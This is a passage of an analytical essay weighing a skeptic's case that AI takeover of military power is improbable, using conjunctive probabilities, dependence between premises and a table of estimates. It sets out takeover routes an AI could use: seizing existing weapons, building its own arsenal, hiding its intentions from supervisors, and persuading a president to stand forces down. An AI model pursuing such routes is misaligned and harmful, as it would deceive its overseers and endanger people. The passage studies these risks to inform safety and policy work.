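Steckler accepts that each obstacle could be overcome on its own, but he thinks takeover is improbable because so many unlikely things would all have to happen.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each of the five premises has a 50% chance of being true, and that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the others. The chance that all five are true is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%.

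Dependence between the premises can change that answer greatly, even if each premise still has a 50% chance of being true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes extremely capable. If it does, each premise has a 90% chance of being true. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance, so the overall chance for each premise is still 50%.

| Assumption | Chance that all five premises hold |
|---|---|
| Five independent premises at 50% each | About 3% |
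| 90% each in half of all futures, 10% each in the other half | About 30% |
| Independent at 50%, except that signs of power-seeking make armed forces cautious and cut the chance of a sufficient handover to 20% | About 1% |

Steckler lists three ways an AI could take over: seizing the existing arsenal, building its own, or getting armed forces not to fight back. If each has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. Additional routes add less to the total chance when they share causes, because they then tend to succeed or fail in the same futures. With the two kinds of future in the table, the chance that at least one of three routes succeeds would be about 47%, compared with 65% for three independent routes with a 30% chance each.

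Multiplying probabilities can also mislead, because splitting an event into more steps can make it look unlikely. Ten steps at 50% each give only about 0.1%. To avoid this, forecasters have to estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. When judging whether people could take back control, for example, they should assume that armed forces have already handed over a great deal to a system they trust.

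### The dispute over dependence

Steckler's obstacles have many different causes, so overcoming one does little to overcome the others. Members of Congress protect jobs in their districts, officers protect the aircraft they trained on, and factories lack Chinese motors. He also thinks some dependence between events favours the skeptic, because early trouble with AI would make people more careful later.

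People who find takeover plausible think greater AI capability would make most of the premises more likely to hold. A more capable AI would be more useful to armed forces, so they would hand over more control to it. It would also be better at coordinating weapons, hiding its intentions and running its own equipment. If the trade-off described in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* is real, capability also affects motive, because an AI that could win easily has less to lose by trying.

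Steckler's Carnegie study describes another common cause, total war, although he doesn't present it as one. Such a war would weaken the political and bureaucratic barriers within weeks, and the cultural ones soon after. Rivals would have the strongest reasons to hand over control just when switching the AI off became most dangerous, so a war would make two of the premises more likely together.

Greater AI capability supports some premises much more than others. A more capable model may be better at deceiving its supervisors, but that alone does not supply the Army with robots or produce rare earths. This makes Steckler's low estimate convincing for the seizure of existing weapons in the next few years. The estimate is less convincing over longer periods, particularly if AI also speeds up engineering and manufacturing. Steckler notes that the Pentagon's procedures suit weapons that take twenty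 years to develop, while AI changes in weeks.

The dispute affects what people think governments should work on now. Steckler wants AI safety advocates to concentrate on poorly controlled military AI, because many of the remedies would also help against takeover and officials are more likely to listen. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, is harsher, accusing the tech world of inventing doomsdays while ignoring a real one. The near miss with the Chinese ship did happen, which is a good reason to fix its causes first. But if most of the premises do share one cause, safeguards that work on today's systems could all fail against a much more capable system.

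### Doing without existing weapons

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. It argues that AI will surpass human ability. A system far beyond that level might not need existing drones or missiles, because it could design its own weapons and get factories or people to make them.

RAND's study gives this view some support, because it describes two dangers that don't involve a military control point. The team could not rule out extinction by engineered pathogens. It also judged that deliberately heating the planet could make it uninhabitable, although it was unclear how AI would help do this.

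If so, locks, crews and limits on command can remove only part of the risk. In the example with three independent routes, making it impossible to seize the existing arsenal lowers the total risk from about 9% to about 6%. The reduction would be smaller if a capable AI chose whichever route was easiest.

Building an arsenal would also be difficult. The United States has a trillion-dollar defence budget and still can't mass-produce cheap drones without Chinese parts. An AI would need the same motors, batteries and chips, and would have to get them without attracting attention. MIRI's supporters can answer that a superintelligence would find better methods, and tests of existing models can't settle whether it would.

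Safeguards on existing weapons also make other routes harder. An AI with its own weapons would still have to defeat or deter the armed forces that people control, and safeguards keep more ships and batteries in those forces. They don't help if the AI persuades a president to order those forces to stand down, because the order would be genuine and the crews would have good reason to obey it.
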